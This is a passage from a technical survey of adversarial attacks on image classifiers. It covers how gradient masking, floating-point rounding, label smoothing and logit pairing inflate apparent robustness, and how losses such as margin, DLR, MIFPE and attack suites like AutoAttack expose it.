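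Mahmood and colleagues traced the cause by hand for two swatches that looked alike. The first had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, which makes the wrong class's probability too small for a normal 32-bit floating-point number, and its gradient was zero. The second had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, a gap of 36.6, and a nonzero gradient. By Barron and colleagues' limits, this gradient should contain only the wrong class's part. SimpleCNN's blank bubbles were probably in the same range, since the wrong class's average probability was about 10^−21. Mahmood and colleagues checked only for zeros, so they would not have noticed a distorted gradient direction.

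To get around the problem, they replaced the cross-entropy with what they call a binary version of the difference-of-logits ratio, a loss from Croce and Hein. With only two classes it reduces to the margin loss. They attacked each model with both losses using Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

| Model | Loss | ε = 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
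| ResNet-20, with swatches | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, no swatches | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, with swatches | Cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | Margin | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

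The cross-entropy results show two of the warning signs from 2018. With ε = 255/255 an attacker can replace the whole image, yet the ResNet-20 trained without swatches still classified every image correctly. For the ResNet-20 trained with swatches, accuracy rose as ε increased. APGD's first step grows with ε, so at larger values it may have reached points where the gradient was zero, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

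Zero gradients probably explain SimpleCNN's 50%. In the version trained with swatches, 498 of the 500 marked bubbles had a zero gradient on the first step, and none of the blank ones did. An attack that made the network misclassify every blank bubble but never changed the marked ones would leave almost exactly half of the bubbles correctly classified.

A model with zero gradients could still be hard to fool. At ε = 8/255, which the researchers consider imperceptible on screen, the ResNet-20 trained without swatches kept 100% accuracy even against attacks using the margin loss. Blank and filled bubbles differ greatly, so they plausibly lie far from the decision boundary. But the same network performed poorly on borderline marks, which a real scanner has to handle. Printing weakened the attacks. At ε = 16/255, the ResNet-20 trained with swatches misread every altered blank bubble on screen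 but classified 96.2% correctly after printing, scanning and noise removal.

Mahmood and colleagues believe they were the first to observe gradient masking in undefended classifiers, but Carlini and Wagner saw a milder version in ordinary digit classifiers in 2016, when small gradients weakened several probability-based objectives.

### Four replacements for the cross-entropy

The remedies either avoid the softmax or shrink the logits before applying it. Let z_π1, z_π2 and z_π3 be the largest, second-largest and third-largest logits, and let Δ be the gap between the top two:

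```
margin     max_{j≠y} z_j − z_y
DLR        −(z_y − max_{j≠y} z_j) / (z_π1 − z_π3)
MIFPE      CE(z / Δ, y)               Δ = z_π1 − z_π2
T-MIFPE    CE(t* · z / Δ, y)          t* recomputed at every step
```

The margin loss keeps its gradient at high confidence, but its value scales with the logits. Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) to remove this dependence. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves DLR unchanged because its numerator and denominator scale together. Dividing by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits also favours points where the second class is close to the first and the third is further behind.

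For logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first belongs to the true class, the margin loss is −18 and DLR is −1, its lowest possible value. Because the two wrong classes are tied, the derivative of DLR with respect to the true class's logit is zero, and an attacker who follows the gradient will raise one wrong logit and lower the other. Exact ties are rare, but this derivative is also small whenever the second and third logits are close.

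MIFPE, short for "minimise the impact of floating-point errors", is a 2023 loss that applies cross-entropy to the logits divided by Δ. The attacker treats Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, Δ is 18 and the scaled logits are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, so the true class gets a probability of 58% and each wrong class 21%. The top two scaled logits always differ by 1, so no class can have a probability above 73%. This works like the temperature calibration used against text models, but the temperature is recomputed for every image at every step.

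Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether 1 is the best gap. They multiply the logits by c = t/Δ and rewrite the cross-entropy gradient so that its main term, before the attack succeeds, is

```
c · (1 − p_π1) · ∇(z_π2 − z_π1)
```

Here p_π1 is the top class's probability after scaling. If rounding adds an error of at most a fixed size, the relative error is smallest when c(1 − p_π1) is largest. A larger t increases c but reduces the probability left for the other classes. The product peaks at t ≈ 1.28 with two classes and at t ≈ 1.46 for the three logits in the example. T-MIFPE uses the value of t that maximizes the product, t*, which depends on the current logits.

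Yu and colleagues compared the losses using 100 steps of PGD with the same step sizes for each loss. The table shows robust accuracy for five of their CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. The last column gives published results from AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
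| Adversarial training with pre-training | 57.07% | 56.27% | 57.07% | 55.12% | 55.09% | 54.92% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

Croce and Hein had found that gradients were almost entirely zero on the neural level sets defence. Any of the four replacement losses cuts this defence's apparent robustness by at least 34 points. The other four defences are all forms of adversarial training, and the choice of loss changes their results by at most about three points.

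MIFPE beat the cross-entropy on 29 of the 30 models in the full comparison, and Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that rounding is a core weakness of the cross-entropy. That is convincing for neural level sets. But adversarially trained networks usually have much lower confidence, and rounding in the seventh digit can hardly account for two points of accuracy. Dividing the logits also changes how much weight each wrong class gets, which would alter the attack's direction even with exact arithmetic. The theoretical choice of t* adds little in practice. T-MIFPE and MIFPE never differed by more than 0.2 points, and MIFPE was slightly better on both ImageNet models.

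It is less clear whether the margin loss or DLR is better. The margin loss gave lower accuracy than DLR on all 30 of Yu and colleagues' models. Croce and Hein had found the two about equal on average over 43 models. With the best version of ordinary PGD, average accuracy was 50.42% for the margin loss and 50.47% for DLR, against 54.84% for the cross-entropy. On individual models, though, the margin loss was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. DLR therefore seems safer for an unfamiliar defence but slightly weaker on most well-behaved ones.

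### When one logit dominates the margin loss

A margin loss can also fail for a reason unrelated to rounding. Its gradient is the sum of two parts, one that raises the strongest wrong logit and one that lowers the true class's logit:

```
∇(z_max − z_y) = ∇z_max + ∇(−z_y)          z_max = max_{j≠y} z_j
```

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the larger part of the gradient can lead an attack away from the nearest adversarial example. In its one-dimensional illustration, the input starts at 0 and the attacker can move it anywhere between −2 and +2. Moving right lowers the true class's logit quickly and the wrong class's logit slowly, so the margin shrinks at first and the attack moves right. The classifier is still correct at +2, but moving left would have raised the wrong class's logit enough to change the prediction. The gradient correctly describes the effect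 of a small step, but it doesn't show where in the interval the prediction changes.

The imbalance ratio uses only the pixels where the gradients of z_max and −z_y have opposite signs. It is based on two totals, the summed size of the combined gradient over the pixels where z_max dominates and the same sum where −z_y dominates, with the larger divided by the smaller. Several defences had a much higher ratio than either an ordinary network or one trained on PGD examples.

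Ma and colleagues then ran 20-step PGD on each part of the margin loss separately. On a network with standard adversarial training, using only one part weakened the attack, as expected. On four more imbalanced defences, raising z_max alone worked better than using the full margin loss. In one case, following −z_y barely changed the margin, while moving in the opposite direction, which raises the true class's logit, sharply increased the loss.

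Past the precision limit, the cross-entropy gradient loses its true-class term but keeps its weighted wrong-class terms, so following it is close to attacking z_max alone. Given the results above, the rounded gradient could be more useful than the exact one on an imbalanced model, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Their remedy, the Margin Decomposition attack, spends its first steps on a single part of the margin loss, raising z_max on some restarts and lowering z_y on others, and then switches to the full loss. It reduced the accuracy of six of the 17 defences they tested by more than two points beyond the best previous single attack. They identified label smoothing, a change to the training labels, as one of the main causes. The ratio can flag an imbalance but does not predict how much an evaluation has overestimated robustness, so an evaluator still has to run the attack.

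### AutoAttack

Since each loss fails on some models, Croce and Hein combined several attacks in AutoAttack and fixed all their settings in advance. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted version of DLR, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, again with nine target classes.
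4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

APGD addresses PGD's sensitivity to the step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. With the cross-entropy loss, it beat the best of six ordinary PGD settings on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were defences with masked gradients, where very large fixed steps worked best.

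The targeted loss, for a wrong class t, is

```
−(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4) / 2)
```

It needs four logits, and the untargeted version needs three, so neither applies to a two-class model such as the ballot classifiers.

AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients, because its other three attacks all depend on them and could fail together. Square Attack is a random search, so it can make progress where the gradient is zero or misleading, but rounding can still hide changes in the score if it works from probabilities.

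The diversity of attacks matters even for models without vanishing gradients. On a model trained with MMA, which varies the size of the adversarial changes during training, T-MIFPE left 47.05% accuracy and AutoAttack left 39.76%. The comparison is unequal because AutoAttack used at least 4,900 iterations and T-MIFPE used 100. But on most of the other CIFAR-10 models, the two accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point, so the extra iterations alone rarely had a large effect.

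Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 classifiers with AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy than published for nearly all of them. Some of the papers behind these classifiers had tried to follow the 2019 evaluation guidelines. Croce and Hein took this as a sign that guidelines were not enough without an attack that needs no tuning. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

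Ma and colleagues have since reported that an ensemble built around Margin Decomposition beats AutoAttack on most of the defences they tested. Yu and colleagues cite work in which attack ensembles still overestimated the robustness of defences that combine several networks, but in 2025 they called AutoAttack the "de facto standard" and used its published results as their reference. AutoAttack was still in use in 2026, although the kernel-machine study from that year ran only its cross-entropy component, which is the one most exposed to rounding.

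## Logit squeezing, logit pairing and label smoothing

Distillation and very long training mask gradients by making the logits very large, which saturates the softmax and makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Logit squeezing, logit pairing and label smoothing avoid this by keeping the logits small, but networks trained with these methods have still looked far more robust than they were. The cross-entropy around an image can have many local maxima, and a gradient-ascent attack may stop at one that is not an adversarial example.

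### The four training losses

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced the two pairing methods and logit squeezing. Label smoothing is older, and many people use it simply to reduce overfitting.

```
clean logit pairing         CE(x, y) + λ ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²         x′: another training image
adversarial logit pairing   adversarial training loss + λ ‖z(x) − z(x̃)‖²     x̃: attacked copy of x
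logit squeezing             CE(x, y) + λ ‖z(x)‖
label smoothing             −Σ_k q_k log p_k(x)       q_y = 1 − s,   q_j = s / (C − 1) for j ≠ y
```

Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two random training images, which usually belong to different classes. The network needs different logits to tell the classes apart, so it can shrink these differences but not remove them. Kannan and colleagues had included this loss as a control and were surprised that it raised accuracy under attack. They guessed that it worked by keeping the logits small, so they tried penalising the logits' size directly, a method called logit squeezing. On MNIST, it did slightly better than clean logit pairing.

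Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) compares an image with its own attacked copy. Its purpose is to teach the network that the copy resembles that particular image, and not merely others of the same class. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, pointed out that it also shrinks the logits, as expanding the square shows:

```
‖z(x) − z(x̃)‖² = ‖z(x)‖² − 2 z(x)·z(x̃) + ‖z(x̃)‖²
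```

Only the middle term rewards similarity, while the other two penalise size. On CIFAR-10, ALP roughly halved the variance of an adversarially trained network's logits, from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding logit squeezing without pairing to adversarial training gave slightly more than half of ALP's improvement.

Label smoothing moves a share s of each label from the true class to the C − 1 wrong ones. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these softened labels, which fixes the gap between the true class's logit and every other:

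```
z_y − z_j = log( (1 − s)(C − 1) / s )
```

With ten classes, the gap is 6.8 for s = 0.01, 4.4 for s = 0.1 and 1.1 for s = 0.75. Summers and Dinneen found that the logits of a network trained with s = 0.75 had a range of about 1.2, compared with 20 for an ordinary network. In *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, Goibert and Dohmatob (2019) rewrite the loss as the usual cross-entropy plus s times the difference between the true class's logit and the average logit of the wrong classes. Smoothing therefore limits only the gaps between logits, and would allow them all to be very large.

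### Smaller logits and the slope near an image

Since rescaling the logits doesn't move the decision boundary, small logits alone can't make a network robust. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, explain the possible benefit with a linear approximation. If the logits were linear in the input, the smallest L∞ change that turns class y into class j would be

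```
ε_L = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖₁
```

The denominator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two gradients over all pixels. By this measure, a network becomes more robust if the denominator shrinks more than the logit gap. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training has this effect and asked whether forcing the logits down would do the same without adversarial examples.

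Label smoothing preserved accuracy under attack only when Shafahi and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the training images. Under 40-step PGD on MNIST, a network trained with label smoothing alone had 0% accuracy, one trained with noise alone had about 12%, and one trained with both had 77%. Combining the two also sharply reduced the denominator of ε_L. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that noise extends the flattening from the training images to the points around them.

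However, ε_L depends on the slope at the image, and the cross-entropy can be flat there but rise steeply elsewhere within the attacker's limit. Shafahi and colleagues checked the formula only against one-step attacks. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the formula predicted 54.97% accuracy, and the network's accuracy under the one-step attack was 56.22%, but 20-step PGD reduced it to 45.84%.

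Dividing the logits by a constant, which overcomes the masking caused by distillation, doesn't help with this kind of masking. With two classes, the cross-entropy rises whenever the margin falls, whatever the temperature, so the division leaves every local maximum in place. The attacker needs different starting points, different step sizes or a different loss.

### A cheap substitute for adversarial training

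Label smoothing and logit squeezing are attractive because they need only one pass through the network per update, while adversarial training with seven-step PGD needs about eight. Kannan and colleagues reported that logit squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy on MNIST under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training.

Shafahi and colleagues went further and proposed smoothing or squeezing, combined with noise, as a possible replacement for adversarial training. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255:

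| Training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD, cross-entropy | 20-step PGD, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing and noise | 92.68% | 52.55% | 48.78% |
| Label smoothing and noise | 90.70% | 53.93% | 40.68% |
| Adversarial training | 87.25% | 45.84% | 46.90% |

Both low-compute methods gave higher accuracy than adversarial training, under the cross-entropy attack and on unaltered images. But switching to the margin loss lowered the label-smoothed network's accuracy under attack by 13 points, so the cross-entropy attack had missed many adversarial examples.

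Summers and Dinneen found that even a small amount of smoothing could greatly weaken a one-step attack. With s = 0.01, accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 rose from 6.1% to 38.3%. Accuracy under PGD rose much more gradually as smoothing increased, and they could not explain the difference. PGD was still the stronger attack, as it should be, so the difference is not one of the 2018 warning signs. But a real gain in robustness would normally appear under both attacks.

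Goibert and Dohmatob tested four ways of distributing the share s among the wrong classes, such as giving all of it to the least likely class. They reported that smoothing was competitive with adversarial training on several datasets, but their adversarial training used only three PGD steps. In a footnote about Carlini and Wagner's attack on two of the networks, they also concede that "more iterations would have broken the models".

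### More steps and more restarts

By then, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, had tested the pairing methods and logit squeezing with a much longer search. They first tried PGD with many combinations of step size and number of steps, then repeated the best attack from many random starting points. They counted an image as robust only if every run failed.

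| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit ε | 76.5/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |
| Default PGD | 40 steps of 2.55/255, one start | 10 steps of 2/255, one start | 10 steps of 2/255, one start |
| Strongest PGD | 200 steps of 50/255, 10,000 starts | 400 steps of 4/255, 100 starts | 400 steps of 4/255, 100 starts |

On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, each attack targeted a random wrong class. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images, first under the default attack and then under the strongest one.

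| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 3.9% → 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% → 4.1% | 2.8% → 0% | 12.2% → 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% → 5.0% | 27.0% → 1.7% | 12.8% → 0.8% |
| ALP, cross-entropy on clean images only | 96.0% → 88.9% | 23.6% → 10.7% | 17.2% → 0.8% |
| Adversarial training, half the images attacked | 95.6% → 88.2% | 18.6% → 7.3% | 25.1% → 9.4% |
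| The same with ALP | 97.2% → 89.9% | 21.8% → 10.5% | 26.3% → 13.5% |
| Adversarial training, all images attacked | 95.2% → 88.0% | 16.0% → 6.7% | 25.5% → 16.3% |
| The same with ALP | 96.6% → 85.7% | 19.0% → 6.4% | 25.4% → 16.5% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing lost nearly all their apparent robustness, and Mosbach and colleagues concluded that both methods only make adversarial examples harder to find. Plots of the cross-entropy around individual images supported this by showing many local maxima where PGD could get stuck.

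For logit squeezing on MNIST, using more and larger steps in the attack reduced accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and adding restarts reduced it further to 5.0%. On CIFAR-10, the change in steps accounted for most of the drop.

Restarts help because the result of a run depends on where it begins. If one start in 1,000 leads to an adversarial example, the chance that at least one of 10,000 runs succeeds is 99.995%. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 runs on individual MNIST images and found that, for some images, only a few starts led to an adversarial example.

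SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries, would have revealed only part of the problem. From a single start, it left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy. This is a warning sign because it is lower than under default PGD, but it is still about 50 points too high. Estimated gradients can lead an attack to the same local maxima as exact ones.

ALP fared better because it trains on attacked images. Under the strongest attack, it raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points when added to adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. When every training image was attacked, it added nothing measurable, and on MNIST accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Mosbach and colleagues therefore conclude that ALP may improve robustness, but by much less than originally claimed. They say it is unclear whether even this gain is real or comes from a distorted loss surface. On Tiny ImageNet, attacking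 all the training images without ALP worked better than using ALP with half of them attacked.

Summers and Dinneen ran a similar test on label smoothing, which Mosbach and colleagues had not covered. They used CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03:

| Training | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 54.7% | 41.7% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training | 50.5% | 46.1% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
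| Adversarial training with ALP | 52.6% | 49.1% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |

The smoothed network looks the most robust of the three under FGSM but is by far the weakest after 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with label smoothing fell to 0.2% after just 20 steps.

ALP's advantage over plain adversarial training shrank from about three points under PGD to 0.7 under SPSA. Summers and Dinneen took this as a sign that ALP masks gradients to some extent. They still considered the remaining gain real, but they ran SPSA on only 1,000 images, too few to establish a difference of 0.7 points.

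Shafahi and colleagues had also checked one of their squeezed networks for masking. Nine restarts lowered its accuracy from 52.3% to 49.86%, and 1,000 steps on the margin loss lowered it from 49.73% to 40.94%. They called the changes slight, although the second left the network less accurate than the adversarially trained one it was meant to replace. They report no attack that combined many steps with many restarts, the combination that broke Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed networks.

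### Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Kannan and colleagues reported that ALP raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet to 27.9%, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training alone. Their attacks used up to ten steps to push the model toward a chosen wrong class, with perturbations limited to ε = 16/255.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a model from the official code release. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 in the released evaluation code reduced accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. The targeted version reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the attacker's chosen class on 98.6% of images. The untargeted version reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

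The attack usually needed more steps on the ALP model than on an ordinary network, but it succeeded on both. Plots of the loss around test images showed that ALP sometimes lowered the loss close to an image and made the loss surface bumpier.

Engstrom and colleagues also criticised the training objective that Kannan and colleagues used. Standard adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted change to each image. Kannan and colleagues kept a loss term for clean images and trained on attacks aimed at particular wrong classes. Such an attack makes an image resemble the chosen class, which may not raise the loss as much as another permitted change would. Mosbach and colleagues later confirmed on Tiny ImageNet that attacks without a chosen class make better training examples for mixed training.

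The test doesn't directly refute the 27.9% figure. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The released model had also learned its labels from clean images only, while their paper mainly recommended combining ALP with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues' results for that combination suggest a gain of a few points on smaller datasets, far less than the 24 points claimed on ImageNet.

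### Mask-AT

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, built a training method that was meant to mask gradients, to find out which ingredients were responsible. They called it Mask-AT. For each training image x, it works as follows:

1. Add uniform random noise of up to ηε to every pixel. With η = 6, the noise can be six times the attacker's limit.
2. Take one FGSM step from the noisy image, then clip the result to within ε of x.
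3. Update the network on the clipped image, using a smoothed label that gives the true class a probability of 1 − δ.

They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and varied the noise η and the smoothing δ one at a time. Without smoothing, increasing the noise raised accuracy on clean images but lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD, which reached 0% at η = 6. PGD was working normally here, and the network was not robust. When they kept η at 6 and increased the smoothing, accuracy under PGD rose to about 75% at δ = 0.75, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

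Most of the masking disappeared when training used ten PGD steps instead of a single FGSM step. Smoothing therefore made the model look more robust than it was mainly when the training attack was weak.

Naseer and colleagues' proof that smoothing always weakens the gradients that update the network fails for confident predictions. The cross-entropy gradient for the true class's logit is the predicted probability p_y minus the label. If p_y is 0.99, this is −0.01 with an ordinary label and +0.09 with a label of 0.9. The second gradient is larger in magnitude and pushes confidence down. The experiment is better evidence than the proof that smoothing can cause masking.

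### An attack guided by a second model

To expose the masking, Naseer and colleagues used a surrogate, a second network whose gradients are intact. An ordinary transfer attack on Mask-AT was weak because adversarial examples made on the surrogate partly exploit that network's own quirks. Their Guided Projected Gradient Attack (G-PGA) therefore uses both networks at every step. Let f and h be the logits of the target and the surrogate, x the original image and x̃ the altered one:

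```
S(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

ℓ_cd  = −log [ exp S(f(x̃), h(x̃)) / ( exp S(f(x), f(x̃)) + exp S(f(x̃), h(x̃)) ) ]
ℓ_nce = CE( f(x̃) ∘ h(x̃) / ‖f(x̃)‖ , y )

maximise   ℓ_nce − ℓ_cd
```

S measures how closely two sets of logits point in the same direction. Lowering ℓ_cd moves the target's output away from its output on the original image and towards the surrogate's output on the altered image. The other term, ℓ_nce, is a cross-entropy computed after dividing the target's logits by their norm and multiplying each by the surrogate's logit for the same class (∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication). The attacker then takes steps along the sign of the gradient within the perturbation limit, as in PGD.

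Naseer and colleagues also tested Feature Scattering and Adversarial Vertex Mixup (AvMix), two published defences that use heavy label smoothing. All the networks in the table used smoothing of at least 0.5, including the one trained with standard multi-step adversarial training. The attacks used ε = 8/255.

| Data | Defence | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | Margin loss, 100 steps | G-PGA, 50 steps |
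|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mask-AT | 93.4% | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| | Feature Scattering | 90.0% | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
| | AvMix | 93.2% | 70.4% | 59.7% | 46.4% |
| | Adversarial training | 86.2% | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mask-AT | 74.2% | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| | Feature Scattering | 74.7% | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |
| | AvMix | 74.5% | 43.2% | 27.4% | 1.9% |
| | Adversarial training | 60.2% | 25.6% | 23.6% | 23.4% |

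G-PGA barely changed the result for adversarial training but removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the other three on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, Mask-AT's accuracy fell from 34.7% after 20 steps to 29.7% after 50, so its real robustness may be even lower.

A surrogate isn't always necessary. Against Feature Scattering on CIFAR-100, AutoAttack's version of PGD left 44.8% accuracy with the cross-entropy and 3.0% with the difference-of-logits ratio. Label smoothing may explain the cross-entropy's poor result. On an image where the network matches its smoothed label, all 99 wrong classes have the same probability, so they get equal weight in the cross-entropy gradient. The attack then moves towards all of them at once, whereas with a margin-based loss it moves towards the strongest one. On CIFAR-10, FAB, another part of AutoAttack, left 40.84% accuracy without a surrogate, about the same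 as G-PGA. The main advantage of G-PGA is speed. On CIFAR-100 it took 88 minutes, compared with 581 for a less compute-intensive version of AutoAttack.

Naseer and colleagues' results for Feature Scattering show one of the 2018 warning signs of masked gradients. On CIFAR-100, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 24.7% accuracy, 20 points less than AutoAttack's gradient-based cross-entropy attack left. Naseer and colleagues nevertheless say that Feature Scattering and AvMix generally pass the 2018 checks.

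### Smoothing on top of multi-step adversarial training

Label smoothing could still be useful as an addition to adversarial training. Naseer and colleagues attacked networks trained with and without it, using standard adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean images against robustness. These are the accuracies under G-PGA:

| Data | Adversarial training, δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | TRADES, δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 |
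|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.0% | 44.7% | 52.8% | 51.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.0% | 23.4% | 25.1% | 25.4% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 46.0% | 46.3% | 55.0% | 55.9% |

Naseer and colleagues cite the drop for TRADES on CIFAR-10 as an example of smoothing reducing robustness. In the other five comparisons, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.9 points. Differences this small could easily come from variation between training runs, so the results give little reason to think heavy smoothing has much effect in either direction.

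Summers and Dinneen obtained a larger gain by combining adversarial training with mild smoothing (s = 0.1), a separate penalty on the size of the logits, a modified pairing loss and mixup, which trains on blends of two images. On CIFAR-10, the combination kept 51.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 5.7 points more than adversarial training alone. Under SPSA, the advantage fell to 2.5 points. The combined network was also 7.3 points less accurate on unaltered images. The method changes several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gain comes from smoothing.

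## Adversarial and private training that hides gradients

Mask-AT hid its gradients mainly when its training attack was weak. Adversarial training lowers the loss only on the images that the attack produces, so a network trained against a weak attack can reach a low loss without becoming robust.

### A min-max problem with two kinds of solution

Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), describe adversarial training as a min-max problem:

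```
minimise over θ:   average over (x, y) of   max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} CE(x + δ, y)
```

The inner maximisation searches for the worst permitted change δ to each training image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the changed images. Solving the inner problem exactly is impractical for a large network, so training uses an attack to approximate the solution. FGSM needs only one gradient per image, while PGD needs one for every step, which makes training several times slower.

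Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that replacing the inner maximum with a one-step attack creates a second kind of solution:

```
robust network:        CE(x_FGSM, y) ≈ max CE(x + δ, y) ≈ 0
degenerate network:    CE(x_FGSM, y) ≪ max CE(x + δ, y)
```

During training, FGSM checks only one point for each image x, a corner of the permitted region that it picks from the signs of the gradient at x. A network can lower its training loss at that point by moving the decision boundary farther away. It can also bend the loss surface so that the gradient leads to a harmless corner, or so that the loss rises and falls again on the way there, as in Gomes's FGSM-trained network. In that last case, FGSM jumps over the peak, but PGD with short steps can find it.

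### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to Inception v3 on ImageNet and saw a symptom of the problem. The network classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones. The table gives accuracy for different values of ε, which is measured in brightness steps out of 255. The "least-likely" attack moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

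| Training attack | Test attack | Unaltered | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Least-likely, one step | The same | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| Least-likely, one step | Least-likely, many steps | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and its change to the image is simple and predictable. Kurakin and colleagues think the network learns to recognise this change and recovers the label from it, an effect they call label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked with the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it. The effect vanished with attacks that don't use the true label and with iterative attacks. They therefore advised against using FGSM with the true label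 to evaluate robustness.

Removing the leak didn't make the network robust, as the last row shows. With ε = 16, an ordinary network kept 0.7% accuracy under the same attack, so adversarial training had improved accuracy by less than one point. Under an untargeted iterative attack, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one (23.2% versus 25.9%).

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017), which introduced cascade adversarial training, disputes the explanation. It reports label leaking even when the attack doesn't use true labels and calls the effect a natural result of adversarial training. It suggests that for some values of ε, a step along the gradient computed at the clean image lowers the loss instead of raising it. On this account, label leaking results from the curved loss surface, and the network doesn't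 have to detect the label in the altered image.

Larger perturbation limits make the problem worse. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports severe label leaking and gradient masking after one-step training on ImageNet with ε = 16/255, and similar problems on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at 12/255 or 16/255. To address this on ImageNet, the paper used a targeted attack with two steps, each half as large, instead of one.

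### Gradients worse than random directions

Tramèr and colleagues examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on the one-step least-likely attack. This attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack achieved on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network's gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network, so they hadn't vanished, but they pointed in less useful directions.

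The next table gives error rates at ε = 16/256. Both networks misclassified 22.0% of unaltered images.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One-step examples from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
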